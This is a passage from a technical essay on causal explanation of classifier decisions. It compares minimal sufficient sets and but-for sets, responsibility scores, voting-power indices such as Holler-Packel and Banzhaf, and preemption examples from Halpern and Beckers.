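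The duality also implies that an input belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal but-for set. Suppose i belongs to a minimal sufficient set S. S without i is not sufficient, so by steps 4 and 5 it shares no member with some minimal but-for set T. But S does share a member with T, and that member must be i. The same argument with the two kinds of set swapped proves the converse.

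Because of this, two tests from different traditions always select the same inputs as contributors to the output of a classifier with independent inputs. Wright's NESS test selects the members of minimal sufficient sets, and Halpern's "part of a cause" selects the members of minimal but-for sets. In the 11-person vote, both select all the supporters and none of the opponents.

Step 3 of the proof above is also the core of Theorem 1 in Chockler and Halpern, which makes Halpern's condition SC2 redundant in a flat model whose output can change. Any change that prevents the outcome must include a member of the sufficient set, and a minimal change of this kind is an actual cause. In the 8–3 vote, any six supporters form a sufficient set and any three form an actual cause. Only two supporters are outside a given six, so any three supporters must include at least one of the six.

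The duality gives a stronger result than the theorem. Every sufficient set shares a member with every actual cause. If the set is minimal, each of its members also belongs to at least one actual cause.

### Was there a single cause?

Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *What caused what?*, argue that each outcome has at most one cause. They adapt their method from integrated information theory, which began as a theory of consciousness. To measure how strongly a set of votes is linked to the result, they average over all the ways in which the other people could have voted, giving each the same weight. For a single output, the strength of the link is

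log₂ (probability of the result given these votes ÷ probability of the result without them)

With 11 voters and a quota of 6, the motion passes in half of all voting patterns. One vote in favor raises the probability of passing to about 0.62, a strength of 0.32 bits. Five votes raise it to 63/64 (0.98 bits), and six make it certain (1 bit, the maximum). Albantakis and colleagues call the strongest set the "actual cause" and prefer a smaller set to a larger one that contains it. Their actual cause is therefore a minimal sufficient set, whereas Halpern's is a minimal but-for set.

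At 6–5, they name the six supporters together as the cause. At 11–0, 462 sets of six supporters are equally strong, and they conclude that one of these sets was the cause but that it is undetermined which. They object to counting all 462 as causes, because each voter would then contribute to 252 of them. They also object that Halpern's causes have five members at 10–1 and three at 8–3, although the motion needs six votes both times.

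The objection about size assumes that a cause should reflect how many votes the motion needs. Halpern's sets instead reflect how many votes would have had to change, which depends on the margin. They also contain the same information about the vote as the minimal sufficient causes, since one can compute the 28 sets of six at 8–3 from the 56 sets of three.

Allowing only one of the 252 causes means that at 11–0 we cannot say whether a particular person's vote belonged to the cause, even if we know the rule and every vote. The account makes up for this with a separate notion, the "actual effect". Under this notion, each supporter's vote did affect the result, with a strength of 0.32 bits at every margin.

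Albantakis and colleagues also discuss a vote with 15 people and three candidates, in which nobody wins if there is a tie for first place. Candidate A wins with seven votes, while B and C get four each. They identify the cause as a set of 11 votes: all seven for A, two for B and two for C. The votes for B and C help to secure A's victory because a vote for one rival is a vote the other cannot get. Given these 11 votes, the other four people could raise either rival only to six.

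The paper overlooks a second kind of minimal sufficient set, which contains six of A's votes and all eight votes for B and C. The one remaining voter could bring a rival to at most five votes, fewer than A's six. The duality again shows that the paper's list is incomplete. If every minimal sufficient set contained all seven votes for A, each of those votes would be a but-for cause, but A still wins 6–5–4 if one person switches from A to B.

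### Degrees of responsibility

The lists of sets do not measure how much each person's vote mattered. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a score for this, the *degree of responsibility*. It is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the input in question. If k people support a motion with quota q, then k − q others must switch before one supporter's vote becomes decisive. Each supporter's score is therefore

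1 / (k − q + 1)

Each supporter's score is one divided by the size of a minimal but-for set. It is 1 at 6–5, 1/3 at 8–3 and 1/6 at 11–0. Opponents of the motion score 0. At 1001–0, each voter scores 1/501. The scores do not add up to a fixed total, since six people each score 1 at 6–5.

We can define a corresponding sufficient score as one divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains the input. For a supporter this is 1/q, which is 1/6 at every margin. The difference between the two scores is clearest if we keep the vote unanimous and change the quota. If one vote out of 11 is enough, each supporter has a but-for score of 1/11 and a sufficient score of 1. If the motion needs all 11 votes, the but-for score is 1 and the sufficient score is 1/11.

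The 2004 score relies on an older definition of cause, which makes no difference in a majority vote but can matter elsewhere. In the story of the prisoner, A loads a gun that B does not fire. A's action would have been decisive if B had fired and C had not, so two changes are needed and A gets a score of 1/3. Dividing one by the size of the smallest minimal but-for set that contains the input avoids this result. A's action belongs to no such set, so A scores 0.

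The score ignores a person's intentions and alternatives, so Chockler and Halpern do not intend it as a moral judgement. They define a separate *degree of blame*, roughly the responsibility someone should have expected to bear, given what they knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

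But-for scores can be averaged in a similar way for votes. If one of the 11 people decides to support the motion and thinks each of the other ten is equally likely to vote either way, the expected but-for score of that person's vote is about 0.40, counting cases where the motion fails as 0.

### How people judge voters

Psychologists have tested whether people assign responsibility in this way. *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios* (Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum, 2015) describes earlier experiments in which participants judged members of teams. When both members of a two-person team failed, participants held each more responsible if the team had needed both of them to succeed than if one success would have been enough.

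The but-for score predicts the opposite of these judgements. If the team needed both members to succeed, correcting one failure would not have helped, so each member scores only 1/2. The sufficient score fits the judgements, because either failure alone was enough to make that team fail. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) explained such results by a second factor, *criticality*, which measures how much the team's chances depended on a member beforehand. If each member has an even chance of success, criticality is 1 when the team needs both and 1/2 when it needs only one, which matches the sufficient scores for the two failures.

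Gerstenberg and colleagues then studied votes, with 208 participants in the United States. They described committees of three or five politicians and varied the members' parties, the party that supported the policy, the number of votes the policy needed and how each member voted. Each participant saw 17 of the 170 resulting situations and rated how responsible a member was for the result, from 0 to 100. Participants rated only members who had voted for the outcome that occurred.

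Ratings rose with the but-for score at every quota, but they also depended on how many others had voted the same way. In the fullest statistical model, raising the but-for score from 1/5 to 1 adds about 12 points to the rating. In a committee of five, going from being the only member to vote a certain way to being part of a unanimous vote lowers the rating by about 22 points. Voting against one's own party adds less than 4 points. This model accounted for 62% of the variation in average ratings, compared with 33% for a model that used only the but-for score and criticality.

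Gerstenberg and colleagues think that people assign more responsibility for unusual votes, and that a vote is more unusual when few others agree with it. The sufficient score could also explain why people assign more responsibility when few others agree. When a vote is decisive, the winning side has exactly as many people as it needs, so a smaller winning side means a higher sufficient score. Participants rated decisive voters most responsible for passing a policy when one vote was enough to pass it, and most responsible for blocking a policy when one vote was enough to block it. Both explanations predict this pattern, and the researchers did not include the sufficient score in their models, so the results do not show which explanation is better.

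Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, asked more specific questions. In their first experiment, 40 participants considered 27 votes in five-member committees and rated how important and how surprising one member's vote was. The researchers describe four of these cases in detail. They are listed here from the most to the least important vote, with the two scores added:

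| Votes for the policy | Votes needed | But-for score | Sufficient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/5 | 1 |

The two unanimous votes are the most direct comparison because they differ only in the quota. Participants considered a vote more important when the policy needed all five votes than when it needed one, which agrees with the but-for score and contradicts the sufficient score. When the policy needed only one vote, the average importance rating fell as more people supported it, by about 32 points between two supporters and five. The sufficient score cannot explain this drop either.

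The but-for score does not fully explain the ratings either. The votes in the first two rows were both decisive, yet participants rated the lone vote about 22 points higher. Langenhoff and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of votes that contributed to the result, and their model of importance combines that number with the but-for score. The comparison is imperfect because the lone voter's party opposed the policy, while the other voter's party supported it.

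The ratings of importance and surprise together predicted how much responsibility participants assigned in a second experiment. In two further experiments, which included policies such as corporal punishment in schools, importance mattered more for judging responsibility, and surprise mattered more for judging whether a vote was morally wrong.

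## Weighted votes and linear classifiers

In the 11-person vote, every vote counted equally, but a *linear classifier* gives its inputs different amounts of influence. It multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and returns 1 if the total reaches a threshold. If every feature is 0 or 1 and no weight is negative, this is a weighted vote, like the one at a shareholders' meeting. The features equal to 1 are the votes in favour, and the threshold is the quota.

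Negative weights fit the same picture. If "has missed payments" lowers an applicant's score, then having missed none is a vote for approval. For an input with the label 1, only two kinds of number matter:

- the *margin*, m, which is the amount by which the total exceeds the threshold
- the *drop* of each feature, which is the most that changing this feature could lower the total

A set of features is a but-for set if its drops add up to more than m. A set is sufficient if the drops of all the features outside it add up to m or less. These tests also work for features with many possible values, such as income, because only each feature's least favourable value matters.

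Mothilal and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a small linear rule, which returns 1 if

0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ ≥ 0.5

For the input 111, the total is 0.6 and the margin is 0.1. Changing x₁ lowers the total by 0.4, so x₁ is a but-for cause. Changing x₂ or x₃ alone lowers the total to 0.5, which still meets the threshold. The minimal but-for sets are therefore {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}, and the minimal sufficient sets are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}.

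Mothilal and colleagues correctly note that no single feature is sufficient here. They also write that x₂ and x₃ are but-for causes of the label 1 only when x₁ = 1, but this condition always holds when the label is 1, since the total cannot reach 0.5 without x₁. Whether x₂ or x₃ is a but-for cause depends on the value of the other. For example, x₂ is a but-for cause in 110 but not in 111.

The heaviest feature, x₁, ranks first on both measures. If all eight inputs are equally likely, x₁ has a but-for alpha of 1 and a beta of 3/4, while x₂ and x₃ score 1/2 on each. With five voters, the two notions can rank two features differently.

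### Five voters with unequal weights

Suppose voters a, b, c, d and e have weights of 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, the quota is 5, and everyone votes in favour. The total is 8, so the margin is 3. A set of voters is sufficient if its weight is at least 5, and it is a but-for set if its weight is at least 4.

- Minimal sufficient sets: ab, acd, ace, ade, bcde
- Minimal but-for sets: ab, ac, ad, ae, bcd, bce, bde

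Voter b has twice the weight of c, but b belongs to only two minimal sufficient sets and c belongs to three. However, b belongs to four minimal but-for sets and c belongs to three.

Voter b scores poorly in the first list because the sets must be minimal. Replacing c with b in acd gives abd, which is still sufficient but no longer minimal, because a and b are enough without d. A heavier voter makes other members redundant, which can reduce the number of minimal sets it belongs to.

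Voting power researchers knew this example long before anyone applied it to classifiers. Holler (2011) describes it in *Pathology or Revelation?* with weights of 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 and a quota of 51, which give the same minimal sufficient sets.

### Scoring features by the sets that contain them

A complete list of minimal sets can be too long to read, but a single set can leave out too much. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) describes a loan rule that approves anyone who is over 20 and borrowing for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. One applicant meets all three conditions. If the bank says only that age and purpose were enough, the applicant cannot tell that the credit score was also enough by itself.

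One solution is to combine the sets into a score for each feature, for example with a *power index*, which game theorists developed to measure voters' influence. The simplest index in *Dimensions of Power*, a guide by Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), compares the outcome with all players present to the outcome with one missing. This is the but-for test for a single input, and it gives all five voters a score of 0 because the motion still passes when any one of them is missing.

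Biradar and colleagues use three indices that look at minimal sets instead:

- The *Holler-Packel index* of a feature is the number of minimal sets that contain it.
- The *Deegan-Packel index* gives each minimal set one point, which its members share equally. A feature's score is the sum of its shares.
- The *responsibility index* is the score already used for the majority votes, one divided by the size of the feature's smallest minimal set.

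They apply these indices to minimal sufficient sets. An earlier paper, *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* by Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick (2021), applies the same indices to minimal but-for sets. The table gives the results for the five voters, with the Deegan-Packel scores divided by the number of sets so that the scores add up to 1.

| Index | Minimal sets used | a (weight 3) | b (weight 2) | c, d and e (weight 1 each) |
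|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel | sufficient | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Holler-Packel | but-for | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Deegan-Packel | sufficient | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.183 |
| Deegan-Packel | but-for | 0.286 | 0.214 | 0.167 |
| Responsibility | sufficient | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Responsibility | but-for | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under the Deegan-Packel index over sufficient sets, b gets 1/2 from ab and 1/4 from bcde, or 0.75 points out of 5. c gets 1/3 from acd, 1/3 from ace and 1/4 from bcde, or about 0.92 points. Sharing out the points narrows the gap between c and b, but c still scores higher. The responsibility index avoids this reversal because it depends only on the smallest set containing each voter, but over but-for sets it gives all five voters the same score.

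Another research group independently proposed the first two indices for sufficient sets, under the name "formal feature attribution". *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) still uses this method and calls it an "unbiased" measure of the influence of features. That description is hard to accept because the same formula ranks b below c for one family of sets and above c for the other.

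Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, build a newer score from minimal but-for sets. They object that a plain test of sufficiency treats all insufficient sets alike, though some rule out more ways of changing the label. For example, fixing a's vote blocks four of the seven minimal but-for sets, while fixing c's blocks only three. Their method gives a set of fixed features credit for each but-for set it blocks, weighted by the number of label-changing inputs that but-for set covers. It then divides the credit among the features according to how much each contributes, on average, when they are added in random order.

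For features with only two values, this version of the score is the same as the Deegan-Packel index over but-for sets. Each minimal but-for set then covers exactly one changed input, and the member that comes first in the random order gets all the credit for blocking it. On average, the members share the credit equally, so a, b and c again score 0.286, 0.214 and 0.167.

### Counting every coalition

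The Banzhaf index, an older measure of voting power, counts a voter's *swings*, which are the sufficient sets that would stop being sufficient without that voter. These sets don't have to be minimal. The five voters have 11, 5, 3, 3 and 3 swings, in the same order as their weights.

Voter b is needed in ab, abc, abd, abe and bcde. The sets abc, abd and abe each include a voter who is not needed (c, d and e respectively), so they are not minimal and the Holler-Packel index does not count them. All three of c's swings are in minimal sets. Of the 25 swings, 10 are in sets that are not minimal, and all 10 belong to a or b.

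Each voter also has the same number of swings under both notions. Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024) prove in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* that the Banzhaf index is the same for both, and so is the Shapley-Shubik index, which is the share of all possible orders of arrival in which a voter's arrival makes the group sufficient. Their proof, like that of the duality, uses the fact that a set is sufficient exactly when the inputs outside it are not a but-for set. This pairs every swing of one kind with a swing of the other. For example, b is needed to make abc sufficient. Since ac is not sufficient, the other three voters, bde, form a but-for set. Since abc is sufficient, de is not a but-for set, so b is needed in bde as well.

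Someone who uses the Banzhaf index therefore doesn't have to choose between the two questions, but the index doesn't distinguish between them either. In a unanimous vote of 11 people, each voter has one swing whether the motion needs only one vote to pass or all 11. The two responsibility scores do distinguish these cases.

### What the axioms settle

Both papers by Biradar and colleagues justify the indices by *axioms*, which are properties that a good score should have, and prove that only one index has each chosen combination. Three of the axioms are the same for Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel:

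- **Symmetry.** Renumbering the features does not affect their scores.
- **Null feature.** A feature that belongs to no minimal set scores 0.
- **Minimal monotonicity.** A feature's score does not fall if it keeps all its minimal sets and gains more, and it stays the same if its sets stay the same.

The axioms for the Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices differ only in what the scores must add up to. If the total must equal the sum of the sets' sizes (15 for the five voters' sufficient sets), Holler-Packel is the only possible index. If it must equal the number of sets (5), Deegan-Packel is the only one. The paper on but-for sets acknowledges that the first total is "not intuitively obvious". The responsibility index has different axioms, which reward membership in a small set and limit how much features can gain by merging into one.

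Biradar and colleagues also prove that no index can satisfy the three shared axioms if its scores must always add up to 1. For example, if a lamp has one working switch and one disconnected switch, the working switch must score 1. If we then connect the second switch in parallel, the first switch is still sufficient alone and belongs to no other minimal set, so its score must stay at 1. By symmetry, the second switch also scores 1, and the total is 2. The Deegan-Packel shares in the table add up to 1, so they must break an axiom. They break minimal monotonicity, because a feature's share can fall when a new set appears that doesn't contain it.

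Biradar and colleagues themselves point out a flaw in Deegan-Packel without this division. If feature 1 can change the label alone, its but-for score is 1. If it can do so only together with any one of features 2, 3 or 4, it has less power but scores 3/2, because it belongs to three pairs. If there were no other sets, dividing by the number of sets would correct the order, giving 1 and 1/2, but would violate minimal monotonicity. This example led Biradar and colleagues to consider indices that also count sets with redundant members, including Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik.

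Minimal monotonicity may not be desirable in every comparison. In another of their examples, a 22-year-old applicant meets none of a bank's four rules for approving a loan. The minimal but-for sets are {age, purpose}, {age, credit score}, {age, bank balance} and {credit score, bank balance}. If the bank deletes two of the rules, only the first two sets remain. Age's Holler-Packel count falls from three to two, but its Shapley-Shubik index rises from 0.417 to 0.667.

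The paper concludes that indices with minimal monotonicity are better for comparing models. But the sufficient sets show why age might deserve a higher score. Under the original rules, age guaranteed the refusal only together with the credit score or the bank balance, and under the shorter list it does so alone. The paper's table shows the Banzhaf index for age falling from 0.625 to 0.375, but this seems to be a miscalculation, since the paper's formula gives 0.75.

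None of the axioms mentions the weights of the features, so they cannot settle whether c should ever outrank b.

### When a lighter vote outranks a heavier one

Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, who study voting power, argue that a heavier voter can match or better any contribution a lighter voter makes. They call an index "pathological" if it can give the heavier voter less power. The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices both fail this test because they rank b below c.

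But-for sets can produce the same kind of reversal. Suppose voter e votes against the motion and the others still vote in favour. The minimal sufficient sets are now ab and acd, and the minimal but-for sets are a, bc and bd. The Holler-Packel index over but-for sets scores b at 2 and a at 1, although a is heavier and is the only voter who could have defeated the motion alone. Létoffé and colleagues use a rule with exactly these sets to prove that all three minimal-set indices can order features differently for the two families.

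A but-for cause belongs to only one minimal but-for set, the one that contains nothing else, because any larger set that included it would not be minimal. Its Holler-Packel score over but-for sets is therefore always 1, the lowest score above 0. But it belongs to every minimal sufficient set, so its count over those sets is the highest possible. The same holds for an input that is sufficient alone, with the two kinds of set swapped. To find inputs that pass one test alone, it is therefore better to count the minimal sets for the other test.

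One of Létoffé and colleagues' objections illustrates this. If the minimal sufficient sets are {1}, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5, 7}, the Holler-Packel index ranks feature 2 above feature 1, although feature 1 is sufficient on its own. The Deegan-Packel index corrects the order, giving feature 1 a score of 1 and feature 2 a score of 2/5. Counting but-for sets also corrects it, because feature 1 belongs to all five but-for sets and feature 2 to only one.

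Their objection to the responsibility index is less convincing. In their example, features 1 and 8 form a sufficient pair, while feature 2 belongs to ten sufficient sets of three. The responsibility index ranks feature 1 above feature 2, but they consider it apparent that feature 2 matters more. The Banzhaf index also ranks feature 2 higher, with 78 swings to feature 1's 38. However, feature 1 belongs to six minimal but-for sets and feature 2 to only two, so their ranking is not as obvious as they suggest.

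Holler defends the Holler-Packel index's reversals by arguing that a larger party can be less welcome in a coalition. If two parties with 20 seats each need 51 votes, they might prefer a partner with 15 seats to one with 45, because the larger partner would make each of them dispensable. This may be true of politicians, but a classifier's features don't choose their partners, so the argument is no reason to rank features this way.

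His other defence does apply to classifiers. He takes an example from critics of the index, in which five people may pollute a lake. The lake becomes polluted if person 1 or at least three of the others pollute it, and all five do. Person 1 belongs to one minimal sufficient set and each of the others to three, so person 1 seems the least responsible according to the index. Holler then asks what would have kept the lake clean. Person 1 and any two of the others would have had to refrain, which gives six minimal sets. Person 1 belongs to all six and each of the others to three, so the ranking is reversed. The Banzhaf index is the same whether one asks what was enough to pollute the lake or what would have kept it clean.

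Holler suggests that a strange ranking may mean we "asked the wrong question". The sets that would have kept the lake clean are the minimal but-for sets of the pollution. His two questions are therefore the same two we can ask about a classifier's output.

Holler and Napel (2003), in *Local Monotonicity of Power*, add that an index must be able to show such reversals if people are to use it to design better votes. Holler links the reversals to votes with an unusual structure. In the five-person vote, for example, a and c have a combined weight of 4, and so do b, d and e. Neither group is sufficient, but each is a but-for set. If exactly one side of every possible split were sufficient, the two families would be identical, as they were in the 11–0 vote with a quota of 6. A reversal can therefore indicate that a rule allows splits in which neither side is sufficient, but it is an unreliable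 sign. An 11-person vote with a quota of 8 also allows such splits, but it never produces a reversal because the votes are equal.

Whether it is an error to rank c above b depends on what the score is supposed to mean. Feature c belongs to more minimal sufficient sets, but a bank that presented this count as the "importance" of each feature would mislead its customers, because b can replace c in any sufficient set that lacks b, and the set will still be sufficient. If each of the other four voters is equally likely to vote either way, b's vote decides the result in 5 of the 16 possible patterns and c's in only 3.

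### The indices on real data

Biradar and colleagues tested six indices over but-for sets on census data. They trained a small decision tree to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and calculated every index exactly for 1,000 people. Most indices gave similar scores, but Holler-Packel differed. They then checked whether changing only the top-ranked feature could change the prediction, and whether the top three features were sufficient for it.

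| Index over but-for sets | Top feature is a but-for cause | Top three features are sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel | 30.5% | 40.3% |
| Deegan-Packel | 87.9% | 85.8% |
| Responsibility | 98.0% | 80.4% |
| Banzhaf | 98.0% | 86.0% |
| Best possible | 98.0% | 86.2% |

Almost everyone in the sample had at least one but-for cause, but the feature with the highest Holler-Packel score was usually not one of them. This is expected because the Holler-Packel index gives every but-for cause a score of 1. The responsibility index always ranks a but-for cause first if there is one, but it often produces ties. The researchers broke ties by the order of the features in the data, so the responsibility results for three features depend partly on that order.

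In their experiments on sufficient sets, Biradar and colleagues used classifiers that other researchers had designed to conceal bias. Such a classifier predicts a defendant's risk score from race alone when the input is realistic, but uses harmless features when it is unrealistic. LIME and SHAP, two popular tools that score features by testing a model on altered inputs, can therefore miss the bias. In one version of the experiment, LIME never ranked race among the top three features. The responsibility index ranked it first for 92% of defendants, and the Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices did so for about 85%.

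These results favour sufficient sets over sampling, but they give little evidence about which index is best. Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel produced identical rankings in that version. The responsibility index's higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because the index allowed ties and ranked each of the two harmless features first for 60% of defendants. A likely reason is that race and the two harmless features together guarantee the label whenever the biased and harmless rules agree. If these three features form the smallest sufficient set, they all get the same score.

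### Finding one set quickly

Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) show in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* that finding one minimal sufficient set for a linear classifier takes little longer than sorting the features. Their result covers naive Bayes classifiers, which treat features as independent evidence for each class. These can be rewritten as linear classifiers because the logarithms of the probabilities add up to a score. Earlier exact methods for naive Bayes classifiers could take exponential time.

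A *greedy* method, which takes the best available item at each step, is enough:

1. Calculate how far each feature could lower the total, and sort the features from the largest drop to the smallest.
2. Add features to the set in that order.
3. Stop when the drops of the features left outside add up to no more than the margin.

In the five-person vote, the margin is 3. After a joins the set, the voters outside it could lower the total by 5. After b joins, they could lower it by only 3, which does not exceed the margin, so the method stops with ab. The result is always minimal, because the method would have stopped earlier if the last feature were unnecessary, and every other feature in the set has at least as large a drop. No smaller set is sufficient, because adding features in this order leaves the smallest possible drop outside the set at every size. Adding features in the same order until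 their combined drop exceeds the margin gives a smallest but-for set, which here is also ab.

This method favours heavy features, so it never finds the sets in which some of c, d and e replace b. We can instead start with all five voters and remove them one at a time in any order, putting a voter back if the rest are no longer sufficient. Trying b first, then a, c, d and e, gives one of the missed sets, ade.

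Marques-Silva and colleagues can also list all the minimal sufficient sets with only a moderate wait between one and the next. But the list may be enormous. Biradar and colleagues prove that calculating the Holler-Packel index exactly is intractable in general, even for weighted votes.

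## Coupled pixels and a parity rule

In the voting examples of the previous sections, changing one person's vote did not change anyone else's. The two tests are harder to apply when one input affects another, or when an explanation only has to hold most of the time. Chockler and Halpern illustrate these difficulties with three small models.

### One pixel switches off another

Suppose an image has two pixels, each with its own power switch. The first pixel lights up whenever its switch is on. The second lights up only if its switch is on and the first pixel is dark. A classifier labels the image "active" if either pixel is lit. When both switches are on, the first pixel is lit and the second is dark.

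Having either power switch on is enough for the label "active". If the first switch is on, the first pixel is lit, and if the second switch is on, one pixel or the other is lit. Neither switch is a but-for cause, because turning off the first makes the second pixel light up, and turning off the second doesn't change the image. Both tests therefore give the same result for the two switches, as they did for the parallel lamp, even though only the first switch is lighting a pixel.

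Chockler and Halpern adapted this model from a story by the philosopher Ned Hall, in which Suzy and Billy again throw rocks at a bottle, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's would have shattered the bottle if hers had not. This is *preemption*, in which one process produces the outcome and prevents a backup from doing so. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl point out that a model containing only the two throws and the bottle cannot distinguish preemption from two rocks hitting at the same moment. They therefore add variables for the two hits:

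- SH = ST (Suzy's rock hits the bottle if she throws)
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH (Billy's rock hits the intact bottle if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit)
- BS = SH ∨ BH (the bottle shatters if either rock hits it)

Here ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". ST and BT are the two throws, which correspond to the power switches. SH and BH correspond to the lit pixels, and BS to the label "active".

Halpern's definition of an actual cause lets us hold other variables at their actual values while we change the candidate cause. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so BH is actually 0. If we hold it at 0 and remove Suzy's throw, no rock hits the bottle and it stays whole. Suzy's throw is therefore an actual cause by itself. Billy's throw is not part of any actual cause, because a set that includes it is not minimal. We must stop Suzy's rock to save the bottle, and stopping it is enough when BH is held at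 0.

Chockler and Halpern's paper contains two slips here. It gives the second equation as BH = BT ∧ ¬BH, which makes BH depend on itself. Halpern's earlier *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) has the correct version. The paper also holds BT, rather than BH, at 0. But Billy did throw, so the actual value of BT is 1, and holding it at 1 would let his rock break the bottle. The paper's conclusion about Suzy is still correct.

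Halpern allows only actual values because people who single out Suzy as the cause cite the fact that her rock actually hit the bottle and Billy's did not. If we could also imagine that Suzy had not thrown, Billy's throw would pass the same test, since the bottle would then shatter only if he threw.

Halpern and Pearl mention another solution, giving the bottle three possible states: whole, shattered by Suzy's rock, or shattered by Billy's. Suzy's throw is then a but-for cause of the bottle being shattered by her rock. But if a classifier returns only "active", its output does not indicate which pixel was lit, so this approach would explain a different output.

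*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds every actual cause in a model like this one. It starts from the opposite outcome, an unbroken bottle, and works backwards to the values that would produce it. The bottle stays unbroken if we set any of four pairs of variables to 0: {ST, BT}, {ST, BH}, {SH, BT} or {SH, BH}. Since BH is already 0, the two pairs that contain it require changing only ST or SH. The actual causes are therefore Suzy's throw and Suzy's hit. The algorithm is practical for models with up to 15 variables, far fewer than the pixels in a photograph.

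A stricter kind of sufficiency also separates the two throws. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, calls a cause *strongly sufficient* if it guarantees the outcome and every link in a chain of intermediate variables leading to it, whatever happens to the variables outside that chain. Suzy's throw guarantees her hit, and her hit guarantees the shattering, whatever Billy does. Billy's throw does not guarantee his hit, because Suzy's rock may get there first. His throw is therefore sufficient only in the weak sense, which assumes no interference in the other variables.

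The difficulty disappears if we treat the pixels, rather than the power switches, as the inputs. The classifier receives an image in which the first pixel is lit and the second is dark. If we paint the first pixel black, the second stays dark, so the first pixel is both sufficient for "active" and a but-for cause of it. Chockler and Halpern note that existing tools would name the first pixel because they ignore the link between the two pixels. Painting over a pixel keeps all the others at their actual values, as Halpern's definition allows. But someone who relied on this answer and turned off the first power switch would still get an active image, because the second pixel would light up.

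### One pixel copies another

The second model has three variables, which we can think of as two pixels, A and B, and a label, C:

- A = B
- C = A ∨ (¬A ∧ B)

Pixel A copies pixel B, and the label C is 1 if either pixel is lit. Suppose both are lit. A = 1 is sufficient for the label, because C is 1 whenever A is. It is also minimal, because if we fix nothing, both pixels may be dark. But A = 1 is not part of any actual cause. Darkening A alone does not change the label, since B is still lit. Darkening B also darkens A and changes the label, so B = 1 is an actual cause by itself. No larger set that contains B = 1 is therefore minimal.

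A = 1 therefore meets all of Halpern's conditions for a sufficient cause except SC2, the link to an actual cause, so SC2 is no longer redundant. The duality between sufficient sets and but-for sets also fails, because the sufficient set {A} and the but-for set {B} have no member in common. The proof relied on being able to change the inputs outside a sufficient set without changing those inside it, but here changing B also changes A.

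Beckers discusses the same model with different letters, and an objection by Rosenberg and Glymour. In their example, a gang leader orders his followers to join him in a murder, and they always obey. They all shoot at once, and any one of the shots would have killed the victim. Under Halpern's definition, only the leader's action is a cause of the death, which Rosenberg and Glymour call "a morally intolerable result". All the other definitions Beckers considers also count the followers' shots. For a classifier, the better answer depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to change the label needs to know only about B, but someone who asks which pixels supported the label would expect to hear about A too.

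Beckers prefers a definition based on strong sufficiency. Roughly, an input value is a cause if it belongs to a strongly sufficient set of actual values that would stop being sufficient if the input had some other value. He arrived at it by combining six kinds of sufficiency with two kinds of necessity, which gave 12 ways to make the NESS test precise. Halpern's 2015 definition is one of the 12.

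Beckers compares the two definitions using the same rule as the three-switch lamp, which lights if switches A and B are both on or if switch C is on. A and C are on in each case below. The cases differ in whether B is on and in how B and C are connected.

| Connection between B and C | B | Is A part of an actual cause (Halpern)? | Is A a cause (Beckers)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | on | yes | yes |
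| B copies C | on | no | yes |
| C copies B | on | yes | yes |
| none | off | no | no |
| B is the opposite of C | off | no | no |
| C is the opposite of B | off | yes | no |

For Beckers, A is a cause whenever B is on, because A and B together are then enough to light the lamp. Halpern's definition also takes into account how B and C are connected. If B copies C, turning off C also turns off B, so C is a cause by itself and A is no longer part of any cause. The last row is the strangest, because A is part of a cause even though B is off and A is not helping to light the lamp. Turning B on would turn C off, and the lamp would then stay lit only because of A. Turning B on and A off would therefore put the lamp out, but neither change would do so alone.

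These cases support Beckers's claim that his definition is more consistent, but another of his examples does not. Five people vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the first person disagrees with all four others, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so everyone goes. Under Halpern's definition, each vote to stay is part of a cause of going. Beckers finds this counterintuitive and writes that his own definition counts only the first two votes.

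But these votes are independent, so by the duality each vote to stay must also belong to a minimal sufficient set. The first person's vote to go and the three votes to stay form one, because if the second person had also voted to stay, the other four would all have disagreed with the first person, whose choice would still have won. Beckers's definition therefore counts the votes to stay too.

### Explanations that hold most of the time

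Chockler and Halpern's definition of a *partial explanation* uses the two shares from the voting example, alpha (α) and beta (β). Each context in the set K has a probability, and X = x is a partial explanation of an outcome with *goodness* (α, β) if it meets two bounds:

- Among the contexts in K where X = x and the outcome both occur, the probability that some member of X = x belongs to an actual cause is at least α.
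- The probability that setting X to x gives the outcome, across all the contexts in K, is at least β.
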